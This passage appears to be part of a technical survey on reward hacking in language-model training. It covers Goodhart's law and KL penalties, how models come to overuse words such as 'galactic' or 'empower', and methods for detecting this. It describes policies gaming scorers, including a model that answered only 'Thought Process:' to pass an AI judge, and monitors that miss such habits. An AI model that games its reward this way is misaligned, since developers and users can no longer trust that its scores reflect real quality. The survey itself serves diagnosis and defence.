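El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a weak case from legal reasoning. The researchers rewarded surface features of the text, and the score for those features rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The features kept increasing until the answers reached the length limit.

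### Why a KL penalty can fail

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, the form Goodhart's law takes depends on how often the score is far from the true quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what this means for the KL penalty. They write the score as true quality plus an error, and ask whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

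If the scorer's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero, yet produce text no better than the original model's. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally writes something that the scorer enormously overrates.

For example, suppose that a share $t^{-3}$ of the original model's answers have an error above $t$. Errors above 100 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them in 1% of its answers raises its average score by at least one point, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that produces errors above 10,000 in one answer out of 10,000 also gains at least one point, at a KL divergence of about 0.002. The same gain therefore requires less KL divergence when the errors are larger. If the share were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is not heavy-tailed,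 a gain of one point would require a KL divergence of nearly 1 in both cases.

The same paper shows that relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of quality if quality has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of quality.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, an automated search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have added about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of about 13. Their theory and measurements seem inconsistent with the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. They suspect this is because the theory's assumption of independence fails, since text that a scorer overrates may also tend to be bad. Repeated words are a plausible example, because each extra copy can add to the score while making the text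 worse.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy-tailed rewards for their experiment. They raised a small reward model's scores to powers as high as the tenth, which preserved their order but stretched the extremes, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the result. They evaluated the trained model with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. With a KL penalty, the scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. They also tried penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large increases in any one answer's probability more heavily. With these, the scores were much steadier and typically rose before levelling off.

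Zhang and colleagues cite attacks that search token sequences directly and find nonsense with abnormally high scores, so reward models may make rare, extreme errors that ordinary sampling misses. They do not claim that ordinary reward models have heavy tails.

The habits in the earlier cases look quite different from catastrophic Goodhart. "Okay" and "galactic" appeared in most answers, whereas a policy that exploited heavy-tailed rewards would leave most answers unchanged. Scores from an AI judge can't be heavy-tailed if they run from 0 to 1, and in CHERRL a fixed bonus of 0.5 was enough to spread a phrase. Common verbal habits are more likely to come from a modest, consistent excess reward and a weak penalty than from rare, enormous errors in the reward.

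### Words and the boat race

The boat-racing program that circled for points is the standard example of specification gaming, but writers disagree about how that term relates to reward hacking. Gao and colleagues treat the two as synonyms and over-optimisation of a reward model as a special case. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) equates them in one sentence and then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. Taken broadly, specification gaming easily covers some repeated phrases, such as a standard sentence about seeing a doctor that satisfies a rubric's criterion to the letter. The term fits less well with a learned reward model, because the specification is whatever the network learned from people's choices, and nobody wrote down that stories should mention galaxies.

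Unlike laps of a lagoon, a repeated word requires very little change to the policy. Putting a word that initially appears in 1% of answers into every answer produces a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6, if training changes nothing else. This figure is the same for a limerick and a novel. The policy that wrote "thoghtwise" in every summary had reached about 250, so a single-word habit needs only a small part of the change that visibly ruins text. Improving a plot, by contrast, means changing many choices that depend on one another. Wang and colleagues make the general point that optimisation shifts towards surface features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

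Words are also much easier for a scorer to detect than sound advice. A network can learn to recognise a phrase from few examples, and a formula such as ROUGE needs none. When a scorer reduces many qualities to one number, the features that still affect the score are often the easiest to measure.

Certain words often correlate with quality at first. For example, polite closings appear in careful answers and technical terms in expert ones. A scorer that learns these correlations will look accurate on ordinary text, so its developers will have no reason to distrust it. But once the scorer rewards a word, the word can spread even if it doesn't correlate with quality. In CHERRL, "empower" and "feel free" were about as common in poor answers as in good ones during early training, and both spread anyway.

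### Is the score or the policy at fault?

The most obvious fault is in the score, since the policy learned what training selected for. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting on these grounds. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an over-optimised model gets better at raising the score, even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks the goal. Gao and colleagues' results support this view. Larger reward models gave better gold scores, but a larger policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

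Skalse and colleagues proved that practically every useful score is wrong about some pair of policies, so an error in the score can't by itself distinguish a harmless run from a ruined one. The amount of optimisation also matters. In the Sudoku experiment with mislabelled grids, optimisation did far more damage than imitation. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and they recommend checking the resulting policy before relying on it.

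The policy's initial tendencies also matter. In Zhao and colleagues' training run, the score's error explains why an empty opener could win, but the model probably settled on "Thought Process:" rather than "Solution" because it already leaned that way.

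## What else makes a model repeat itself?

The model that answered only "Thought Process:" depended on a judge that accepted the phrase, but a language model can also repeat itself when no score favours the repeated words. The cause may be how software picks each token, what people like to read, or the text the model learned from.

### Loops from choosing the likeliest token

Decoding is the procedure that picks each token from a model's probabilities. The simplest form, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried several procedures on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had only learned to predict web text. They generated passages of up to 200 tokens and checked how many ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages did. Sampling tokens according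 to their probabilities reduced this to 0.22%, close to the 0.28% for human text.

Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more likely. This held for most phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. They suggest that human writing avoids such loops because people try not to state the obvious, so good text is rarely the most probable text.

Researchers disagree about how much of this repetition comes from decoding. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue that the training objective leads models to give repeated sequences too much probability. They reduced repetition by training against it, while still using greedy decoding. Later researchers credit *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) with linking a model's repetition to repetition in its training text. None of these explanations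 involves a reward for doing a task well.

More randomness usually breaks a loop, but top-p sampling, a common setting, can prevent this. It samples from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and each token of a ten-token phrase has a 92% chance of continuing the loop. Ordinary sampling would complete another copy with probability $0.92^{10}$, or about 43%, so the loop would soon end. Top-p sampling keeps only the 92% token at every step, so the loop cannot end unless the probabilities change.

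Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested this on 11 open models by feeding them up to 200 copies of a sentence or other short text. With $p$ at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the texts were locked in this way through the last ten repetitions, but none were locked under ordinary sampling. A loop that persists despite some randomness is therefore not necessarily caused by a reward.

### Why reasoning models get stuck

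Loops had become less common as models improved, but they returned with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on a high-school mathematics competition and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it was trained to imitate.

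A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, and show how such errors can arise. Suppose that at a hard step the teacher makes the right move 70% of the time and starts again 30% of the time. A student that hasn't learned to distinguish the right move from four wrong ones will spread the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Starting again is now the most likely choice at 30%, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Small models they trained on a maze-like task got stuck in this way.

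Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, reduced the looping. It didn't correct the errors, and the small models' responses were still longer than the teacher's. Light reinforcement learning made little difference. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which received it, looped about as often as Phi-4-reasoning, which didn't.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Loops of repeated sentences occurred in 4% to 45% of responses from open reasoning models but in under 3% from models without reasoning training. Loops of repeated digits occurred in every kind of model and persisted even at a temperature of 1.0. Words such as "Wait" and "But" became unusually frequent before the sentence loops began.

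Repetition of "Wait" is harder to classify than GPT-2's loops, because training may have made the word too common. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, cites the company Liquid AI, which lists over-trained tokens such as "Wait" among the causes of "doom loops". If a reward for correct answers had favoured "Wait" because double-checking helps, that reward would have contributed to the loop. But the loop itself would receive no reward, since a response that never reaches an answer can't be marked correct. The Jais developers also addressed loops before their main reinforcement learning stage, so the problem did not depend on that stage.

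Decoding loops usually repeat a phrase word for word within one answer, and the phrase depends on the prompt. They can't explain why so many of the counselling replies began with "Okay", because the first word of a reply can't repeat anything earlier in that reply.

### Words that raters really like

A model may also repeat words because the people who compare answers for its training prefer them. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts and that had recently spread in published ones. In PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024. The 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ordinary training text is unlikely to have caused the overuse.

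Juzek and Ward then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words, but the result was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. The researchers had also used ChatGPT to work the chosen words into the abstracts, which may have made the writing worse.

Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compares a version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model trained only to predict text with a version also trained to be an assistant. The assistant training included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the generator using people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. Both versions continued 9,853 abstracts from 2020. The assistant version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared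 with 0.6 for the other version.

That percentage is unreliable because a rate of 0.6 per million in a sample of 2.3 million words means only one or two uses. "Radar" rose by about 2,590% only because some of the abstracts were about radar and the assistant kept to the topic. The assistant had also received instruction tuning and safety training, which Juzek and Ward consider unlikely causes but cannot rule out with their comparison.

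They therefore tested people's preferences more carefully. The assistant wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, and the researchers discarded any that contained well-known AI words such as "delve". They scored the rest by how many of the newly identified words they contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps, matched for length.

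The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and 90% were from Africa. The researchers excluded 187 of them (46.8%), mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants preferred the abstracts with more of the words in 52.4% of their 4,039 ratings.

The evidence for this preference is weaker than the paper's significance tests suggest. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although 213 people supplied them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it reports a significant result only because it compares the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The standard error implied by that analysis is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce.

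In Juzek and Ward's experiment, only 46.6% of ratings favoured the word-heavy abstract when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. They suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had. The abstracts in a pair could also have differed in sentence structure or other features of style, although the researchers saw no clear pattern when they read them.

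If the preference is real, training could amplify it substantially. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score lead of about 0.1. DPO is derived from the same penalised objective as the earlier formula for the best policy. In that formula, a lead of this size multiplies the odds by about 2.6 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 120 at $\beta = 0.02$. However, the lead is for a whole abstract with many favoured words, so each word's share would be smaller.

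### Is it reward hacking if raters like the word?

Whether overusing a word that raters like counts as reward hacking depends on why they like it and on whom the designers want to please. Juzek and Ward suspect that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, those words earn high scores, and overusing them fits the broad definition of reward hacking.

If raters enjoy the word, the score is accurate for each answer. But a rater sees two texts at a time, while a regular user may read hundreds of answers and tire of a word that was pleasant at first. The score doesn't measure how the answers read together. A developer who wants to please regular users could still call the result reward hacking in the broad sense, but correcting the ratings of individual answers would not fix it. Raters would have to see many answers at once, or the training objective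 would have to include variety.

### When training narrows the range of answers

A word can also become common because the model now writes fewer kinds of answer. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Later work has tried to find out why this happens and at what stage.

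A weak KL penalty can make a model repeat itself even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a hopeful ending to a sad one, odds of 1.5 to 1, and that the original model writes both equally often. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, 60% of stories end hopefully, which matches people's tastes. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so 98% of stories end hopefully.

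*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that preference training exaggerates majority tastes when groups disagree. The paper attributes the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which both keeps the policy varied and keeps it close to the reference model. It proposes setting the strength of these two effects separately.

Raters' preferences may add to the repetition. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to prefer answers that the original model already found likely, even among equally correct ones. Training on these preferences makes conventional wording even more common. The paper also reports that fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety, and that some fine-tuned models produce answers more varied than the data they are meant to match.

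In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's variety.

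| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety occurred before reinforcement learning, and the versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety. The Think version lost the most at the imitation stage, where it learned from the reasoning of only two other models. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which imitation preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data determines which stage reduces variety.

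Olmo 3's answers converged in meaning more than in vocabulary. On story prompts, the Think version's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This loss of variety doesn't by itself explain why a model repeats one particular word. The narrower answers weren't worse, either, since an AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time.

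Turning off the Think version's written reasoning did not bring the variety back. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss can't be repaired after training. They used a single temperature throughout, so they didn't test whether more random decoding would help, but they cite other research that found changing the temperature was not enough.

### Elias and the lighthouse

A model may also have learned a word from its training examples, as happened when "goblin" entered OpenAI's fine-tuning data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) investigated why models from several companies repeat the same words in stories. They asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, for 20,000 stories with prompts as simple as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3%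 of the stories, and over half the stories had a lighthouse.

Only the Allen Institute publishes its training data, so the researchers searched that data for the words. The words were rare in the web text used for initial training. The researchers found 78,958 stories in the data for later stages, and 3,053 of them contained at least one of the 11 words. The share of stories with at least one of the words was 3.0% in the imitation data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

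*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes this as tracing the pattern end to end, which overstates the result. A model that only imitated those stories would use one of the words in about 4% of its own stories, not in most of them. "Elias" occurred 52.7 times per million words in the later-stage stories and 2,428 times per million in the generated ones. The examples may have supplied the name, but something else must have made it so common in the generated stories.

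Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may steer models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, both frequent in the other stories, and towards the safest material. They leave this for others to test. The prompts probably matter too. Many of the training stories answer requests for particular characters or settings, whereas "Write a story" specifies neither, so a model's default choices appear more often. The researchers looked only at the accepted answer in each preference pair. Comparing accepted with rejected answers would have shown whether lighthouses were more common in the accepted ones.

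If a model is only copying its examples, it should start using the word soon after it is trained to imitate them, even without any reward. Copying alone does not explain a word that is rare in the examples and becomes much more frequent only during reinforcement learning.

### A run that stopped learning

Reinforcement learning can also leave a model repeating something that no longer earns it any reward. The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was −1 for each character above or below that length, so a 20-character summary scored 0 and a 100-character summary scored −80.

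The model soon began to fill every answer with random numbers, up to the limit of 256 tokens. All eight answers in a group were then 256 characters long and earned −236. Because the rewards were equal, every answer had an advantage of zero, and the model stopped improving before it had seen 1% of the data.

The post calls this reward hacking, but −236 is a very poor score. The label fits only if the earlier answers scored even worse. They could have, because the reward counted characters while the limit counted tokens. An English token averages about four characters, so an English answer that ran to the limit would have scored about −1,000, and replacing the words with single digits would have raised the score. If the earlier answers were ordinary one-sentence summaries, the digits lowered the score and the run was a training failure.

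When the rewards were equal, only the KL penalty could still change the policy, and its strength was just 0.001. The divergence from the original model fell to about 0.05, but the reward stayed flat. This may be because the repetition sustains itself. After a long run of digits, the original model would also expect more digits, so continuing the run would add little to the penalty.

### Telling the explanations apart

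These causes can combine. Raters may slightly favour a word, preference training may exaggerate that bias, and the next model may then learn from the resulting answers. The table gives the typical signs of each cause acting alone. In the table, a change of decoding means more random sampling.

| Explanation | Does the score rise with the word? | When does the habit appear? | Does it survive a change of decoding? |
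|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes, by more than the text improves | While training on the score | Usually |
| Decoding loop | No | Within an answer, even without reward training | Often not, but some loops lock |
| Raters' real taste | Yes, and readers new to the word agree | During preference training | Usually |
| Loss of variety | Not necessarily; other wordings may score as well | During imitation or preference training | Largely |
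| Copied examples | Not necessarily | After imitating text with the word | Usually |
| Failed training run | No, once all answers score the same | When rewards become equal and stay flat | Probably |

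## How can word-level reward hacking be detected?

In reward hacking, unlike in the other explanations, adding a word or phrase raises the score by more than it improves the text. Developers can't see this by reading a few answers. They have to count the phrase, find out when it became more common, test the scorer on edited text, and ask readers who don't know the test's purpose to judge the text. Counting comes first because it is easy and because a phrase that seems to be everywhere may be no more common than before.

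### Count the phrase

For repetition within an answer, a common measure is the share of n-grams that repeat an earlier one:

$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

The string "to me to me to me" contains four three-word sequences but only two distinct ones, so its $\text{rep}_3$ is 50%.

Papers use different formulas for repetition, so two scores are comparable only if the same program produced both. Length also affects the score, because a longer text has more chances to reuse a phrase. One way to correct for length is the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which averages the share of distinct words in a short window as it slides through the text.

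*SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures in an automatic check. The researchers trained language models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, using a parser (a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence) as the main scorer. The check flags a model if more than 15% of the four-token sequences in a text are repeats, or if MATTR falls more than 0.10 below the original model's value. Such thresholds can miss a real decline. When the researchers trained a Danish model on the parser's score alone, its MATTR fell from 0.903 to 0.831, a clear loss of variety but too small to trigger the check. A comparison with a different parser did flag the model.

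N-gram measures also miss a single overused word. A story can use "galactic" nine times in nine different phrases without repeating any three-word sequence, so developers need to count individual words as well.

The basic measure of repetition across answers is the share of answers that contain the phrase. Developers run the trained model and the reference model on the same held-out prompts, with the same decoding settings, and compare the two shares. They should count answers rather than occurrences, because one looping answer could contain the phrase hundreds of times. The prompts should have little in common, and none should contain the phrase.

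If nobody has a particular phrase in mind, a program can compare the frequency of every word and short phrase in the two sets of answers and list the largest increases. Among 100,000 words and phrases, some will become more frequent by chance, so developers can use half of the prompts to pick candidates and the other half to measure how much their frequency increases.

Counting works only for habits with fixed wording. To find looser ones, such as asking a patient several questions at once, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read a sample of 32 answers every five training steps, two for each of 16 prompts. Labels showed which answers had scored above the average for their prompt. The researchers kept a suspected pattern only if the model found evidence of it under at least two prompts. A sample this small usually includes enough examples of common habits but not of rare ones. If 10%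 of answers have a habit, at least two of the 32 will show it about 84% of the time, compared with about 4% of the time if 1% of answers have it.

### Date the rise

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. They can run each checkpoint on the same held-out prompts, plot how often a suspect phrase appears, and compare that curve with the training score, a held-out judge's score, the KL divergence from the reference model and the average answer length.

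If the phrase results from reward hacking, its frequency should rise along with the training score while the held-out judge's score gains little or falls. A phrase that was already common before reinforcement learning needs another explanation, such as copied examples. The KL curve shows how much else has changed. Adding one word to every answer raises the divergence by only a few units, so a much larger increase means the phrase is only part of a bigger shift.

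Longer answers can cause a false alarm by raising the share of answers that contain a word. If a word occurs at random about once in every 1,000 tokens, a 200-token answer has an 18% chance of containing it, and a 600-token answer has a 45% chance. Training that lengthens answers from 200 to 600 tokens would therefore more than double the share with the word. The word's rate per 1,000 tokens would stay the same, which would show that length caused the increase.

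The held-out judge is useful only if it doesn't share the training scorer's errors. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues used Stanza, a parser trained on different data, and flagged a model if the parser used for training accepted the model's sentences much more readily than Stanza did, with a gap of 0.20 as the limit. This rule was useless for Icelandic, because the gap was already 0.465 before any training. The Icelandic version of Stanza they used was trained on historical texts, so it was a poor match for modern prose.

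They therefore looked at changes from the starting point. One reinforcement learning method raised the share of Icelandic texts that passed the training parser from 70.4% to 82.7%, while the share that passed Stanza fell from 75.8% to 71.8%. The researchers flagged this run and a GRPO run in which the share that passed Stanza fell by one percentage point. The evidence against the GRPO run is weak, because with 400 test prompts, chance could easily produce a one-point difference.

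CHERRL, the environment in which researchers added a known bonus to a clean score, allows a more exact date. At each training step $t$, Wang and colleagues calculate the average gap between the training reward and the clean score over all $N_t$ answers:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(r_i^{\text{train}} - r_i^{\text{clean}}\big).$$

They also calculate how common the rewarded pattern is among the high-scoring answers $H_t$, which are those with a training reward of at least 0.99:

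$$M(t) = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of answers in } H_t \text{ with the pattern}}{\text{number of answers in } H_t}.$$

Each signal is averaged over five steps to reduce noise, then compared with an onset threshold. The thresholds are 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 for the gap and 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% for the share.

$M(t)$ responds early because the bonus lowers the clean score that an answer containing the phrase needs to count as high-scoring. With a bonus of 0.5, that answer needs only 0.49, while an answer without the phrase needs 0.99. A high $M(t)$ alone could just mean that good answers tend to contain the phrase, so the onset also depends on the gap.

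The onset of a habit can be dated more precisely for some phrases than for others. The range of possible onsets was much wider for "empower" than for "feel free", because words from the "empower" family already appeared in some answers before the habit began.

An ordinary training run has no clean score, but developers can use a held-out judge's score instead. Since two judges' scores are rarely on the same scale, developers can express each judge's scores in standard deviations from its average at the start of training. They can also compare how often the phrase appears in the highest-scoring tenth of answers with how often it appears in all answers. If the two rates are equal, the phrase is not connected to high scores.

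People can tell when a habit began by reading a model's answers, if they know what to look for. Five of CHERRL's researchers read 120 answers from before, around and after the onset in four runs, without knowing which step each came from. They labelled the rewarded pattern as absent, emerging or dominant. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on each of the rest. However, they had a description of the pattern, so their agreement doesn't mean that an unprompted reader would have noticed it.

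Even if the curves match perfectly, the score may favour something that comes with the word, such as the grand plots of the "galactic" stories, rather than the word itself.

### Test the scorer on edited text

The insertion test adds the phrase to copies of finished answers that lack it, then scores both versions. The deletion test removes the phrase from copies of answers that contain it and scores both versions. OpenAI's goblin audit used neither test.

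*DynaCF* (2026) gives formulas for this kind of comparison. They start from a pair of answers to the same prompt, the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. The preferred answer's lead, or margin, is

$$m = R(y^+) - R(y^-),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. An edited version $y^{\text{cf}}$ of the preferred answer keeps its content but loses a surface feature, such as a stock expression, and its margin is

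$$m^{\text{cf}} = R(y^{\text{cf}}) - R(y^-).$$

The paper records the size of the change, $|m - m^{\text{cf}}|$, and whether $m^{\text{cf}}$ is below zero, meaning the edit reversed the ranking. The rejected answer affects only the second measure, because it cancels out of the first, leaving $|R(y^+) - R(y^{\text{cf}})|$. For a suspected phrase, it is better to keep the sign of the change, because a phrase that lowers the score as often as it raises it is not a high-value token.

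Both the size and the consistency of the effect matter. A phrase might raise the score in nearly every pair, but by so little that ordinary differences in quality outweigh it. Dividing the average change in score by the typical spread of scores among answers to the same prompt shows whether the effect is likely to influence training.

The edit itself can distort the result. Any added phrase makes the answer longer, and some scorers favour length. Adding an unremarkable phrase of the same length to another copy of the answer shows how much of the gain comes from length alone. An added phrase also has to go where a writer might put it, which is easy for "Okay" at the start of a reply. Cutting a word can change the meaning too. Removing "galactic" from "the galactic fleet" may make the sentence vaguer as well as shorter, so replacing it with a word such as "distant" is a fairer test.

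When a feature is spread throughout a text, researchers often ask a language model to rewrite the text without it, but the model may also tidy other things. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes earlier work that corrects for this by rewriting twice, first to remove the feature and then to put it back. Both rewrites have been through the model, so comparing them with each other instead of with the original cancels much of the effect of the accidental tidying.

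Developers can also submit the phrase as the whole answer. Researchers used this test to find that AI judges would accept the bare word "Solution". A high score for an empty phrase is strong evidence that the scorer is faulty, but a low score doesn't rule out a fault, because the phrase may raise the score only when it accompanies a real answer.

### Scan the whole vocabulary

Insertion tests require choosing a suspected word in advance. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing every token. The study used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for each model based on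 Llama 3 and 256,000 for each based on Gemma 2.

The rankings differed widely, even between two reward models from the same developer. One had "love" and "wonder" near the top, along with "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, while the other had "freedom" first. The lowest-ranked words in the first model were slurs and words for violence, but in the second they were mostly scraps of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, so a policy trained with either model might learn to avoid those words. Because rankings can differ this much, a phrase that one reward model overrates may get no extra reward from another, and developers have to run these tests on the reward model they used in training.

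The reward models tended to score common English words higher than rare ones. For the "greatest thing" prompt, this effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the pattern, but the effect remained significant in five models after the researchers controlled for this. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the effect was significant in eight models. Christian and colleagues think reward models inherit this bias from the language models they are built on, and that it may contribute to bland writing.

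Tokens that score well on opposite questions are more suspicious than tokens that rank high on only one list. "Love" is a reasonable answer for the best thing ever, so its high rank there isn't suspicious. Only a few tokens scored highly as both the best and the worst thing ever, including "sonder" and noncommittal answers such as "depends". A policy could use such a token under many prompts and be rewarded each time.

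The method doesn't extend to long text. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers, so the researchers switched to an automated search that starts with a string and swaps tokens to raise the score. For the smallest reward model, the best single token was "LOVE", at 4.56. The search found a three-token answer, "LIFE." with two asterisks in front of it, that scored 9.45. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 4.9 points means that people should prefer the second answer more than 99% of the time, which is implausible when the answers differ only in a noun and some punctuation. The search isn't exhaustive, so it can't rule out faults that it doesn't find.

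A word's score as a one-word answer to an odd question is weak evidence of its effect in the middle of a counselling reply. A more relevant scan would insert each candidate at the same position in a set of typical answers and rescore them. Doing this for a whole vocabulary would take a lot of compute, but it is practical for the few hundred phrases whose counts rose most.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that leading reward models can score gibberish above good answers.

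### Ask readers who don't know what is at stake

When adding a phrase raises a text's score, the phrase may have made the text better. For example, "Please see a doctor today" greatly improves some medical answers. People, ideally from the text's intended audience, need to judge whether the phrase justifies the higher score.

The readers see the same pairs as the scorer, with the two versions in random order. They pick the better version or call it a tie, without knowing which phrase is being tested. If their preference for the phrase is about as strong as its effect on the score, the phrase is not a high-value token.

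Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues ran a blind test of this kind on whole texts. Native speakers compared continuations by the original and trained models, with three judging each of 43 Icelandic and 44 Danish pairs. Excluding ties, the speakers preferred the trained model in 80% of the Icelandic comparisons and 69% of the Danish. The significance test counted each pair once, to avoid treating three opinions about the same pair as independent results.

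Comparing whole texts shows whether training helped overall, but not whether a particular phrase helped, because the texts differ in many other ways. To test the phrase, developers also need to compare pairs of texts edited to differ only in that phrase.

Readers should also see batches of answers, perhaps twenty at a time from each model, because edited pairs can't show whether a phrase becomes tiresome with repetition. Some readers may reject a word they associate with AI, such as "delve", so it helps to ask them afterwards whether they noticed anything.

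### Can software do the detecting?

Checking every phrase by hand is slow. Several research groups have tried to automate it, but few have tested their detectors on repeated words.

CHERRL provides the most relevant test. Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model that can use tools, and gave it the logs of the six runs in which hacking had developed. The logs contained the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores for each step, but not the clean scores or any hint of which feature earned the bonus. The agent could read samples, count words and run its own analysis programs. For comparison, the researchers gave the same logs to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. They also tried two fixed monitors, which read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time. One monitor also saw the scores.

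The table shows the results for the two runs that rewarded particular words. The costs are averages over four of the runs.

| Detector | "empower" (onset 116) | "feel free" (onset 91) | Runs missed, of six | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERRL's agent | 132 | 86 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 151 | 110 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 218 | 93 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Fixed monitor | 169 | no alert | 3 | under $0.01 |
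| Fixed monitor with scores | 190 | no alert | 3 | under $0.01 |

CHERRL's agent found all six onsets. The Claude Code versions also found all six but dated them less accurately. Both fixed monitors missed the same three runs, the only ones on health questions, and seeing the scores didn't help. They probably missed these runs because they judged each step separately. An answer that ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more looks normal on its own, and the habit is visible only when early answers are compared with late ones.

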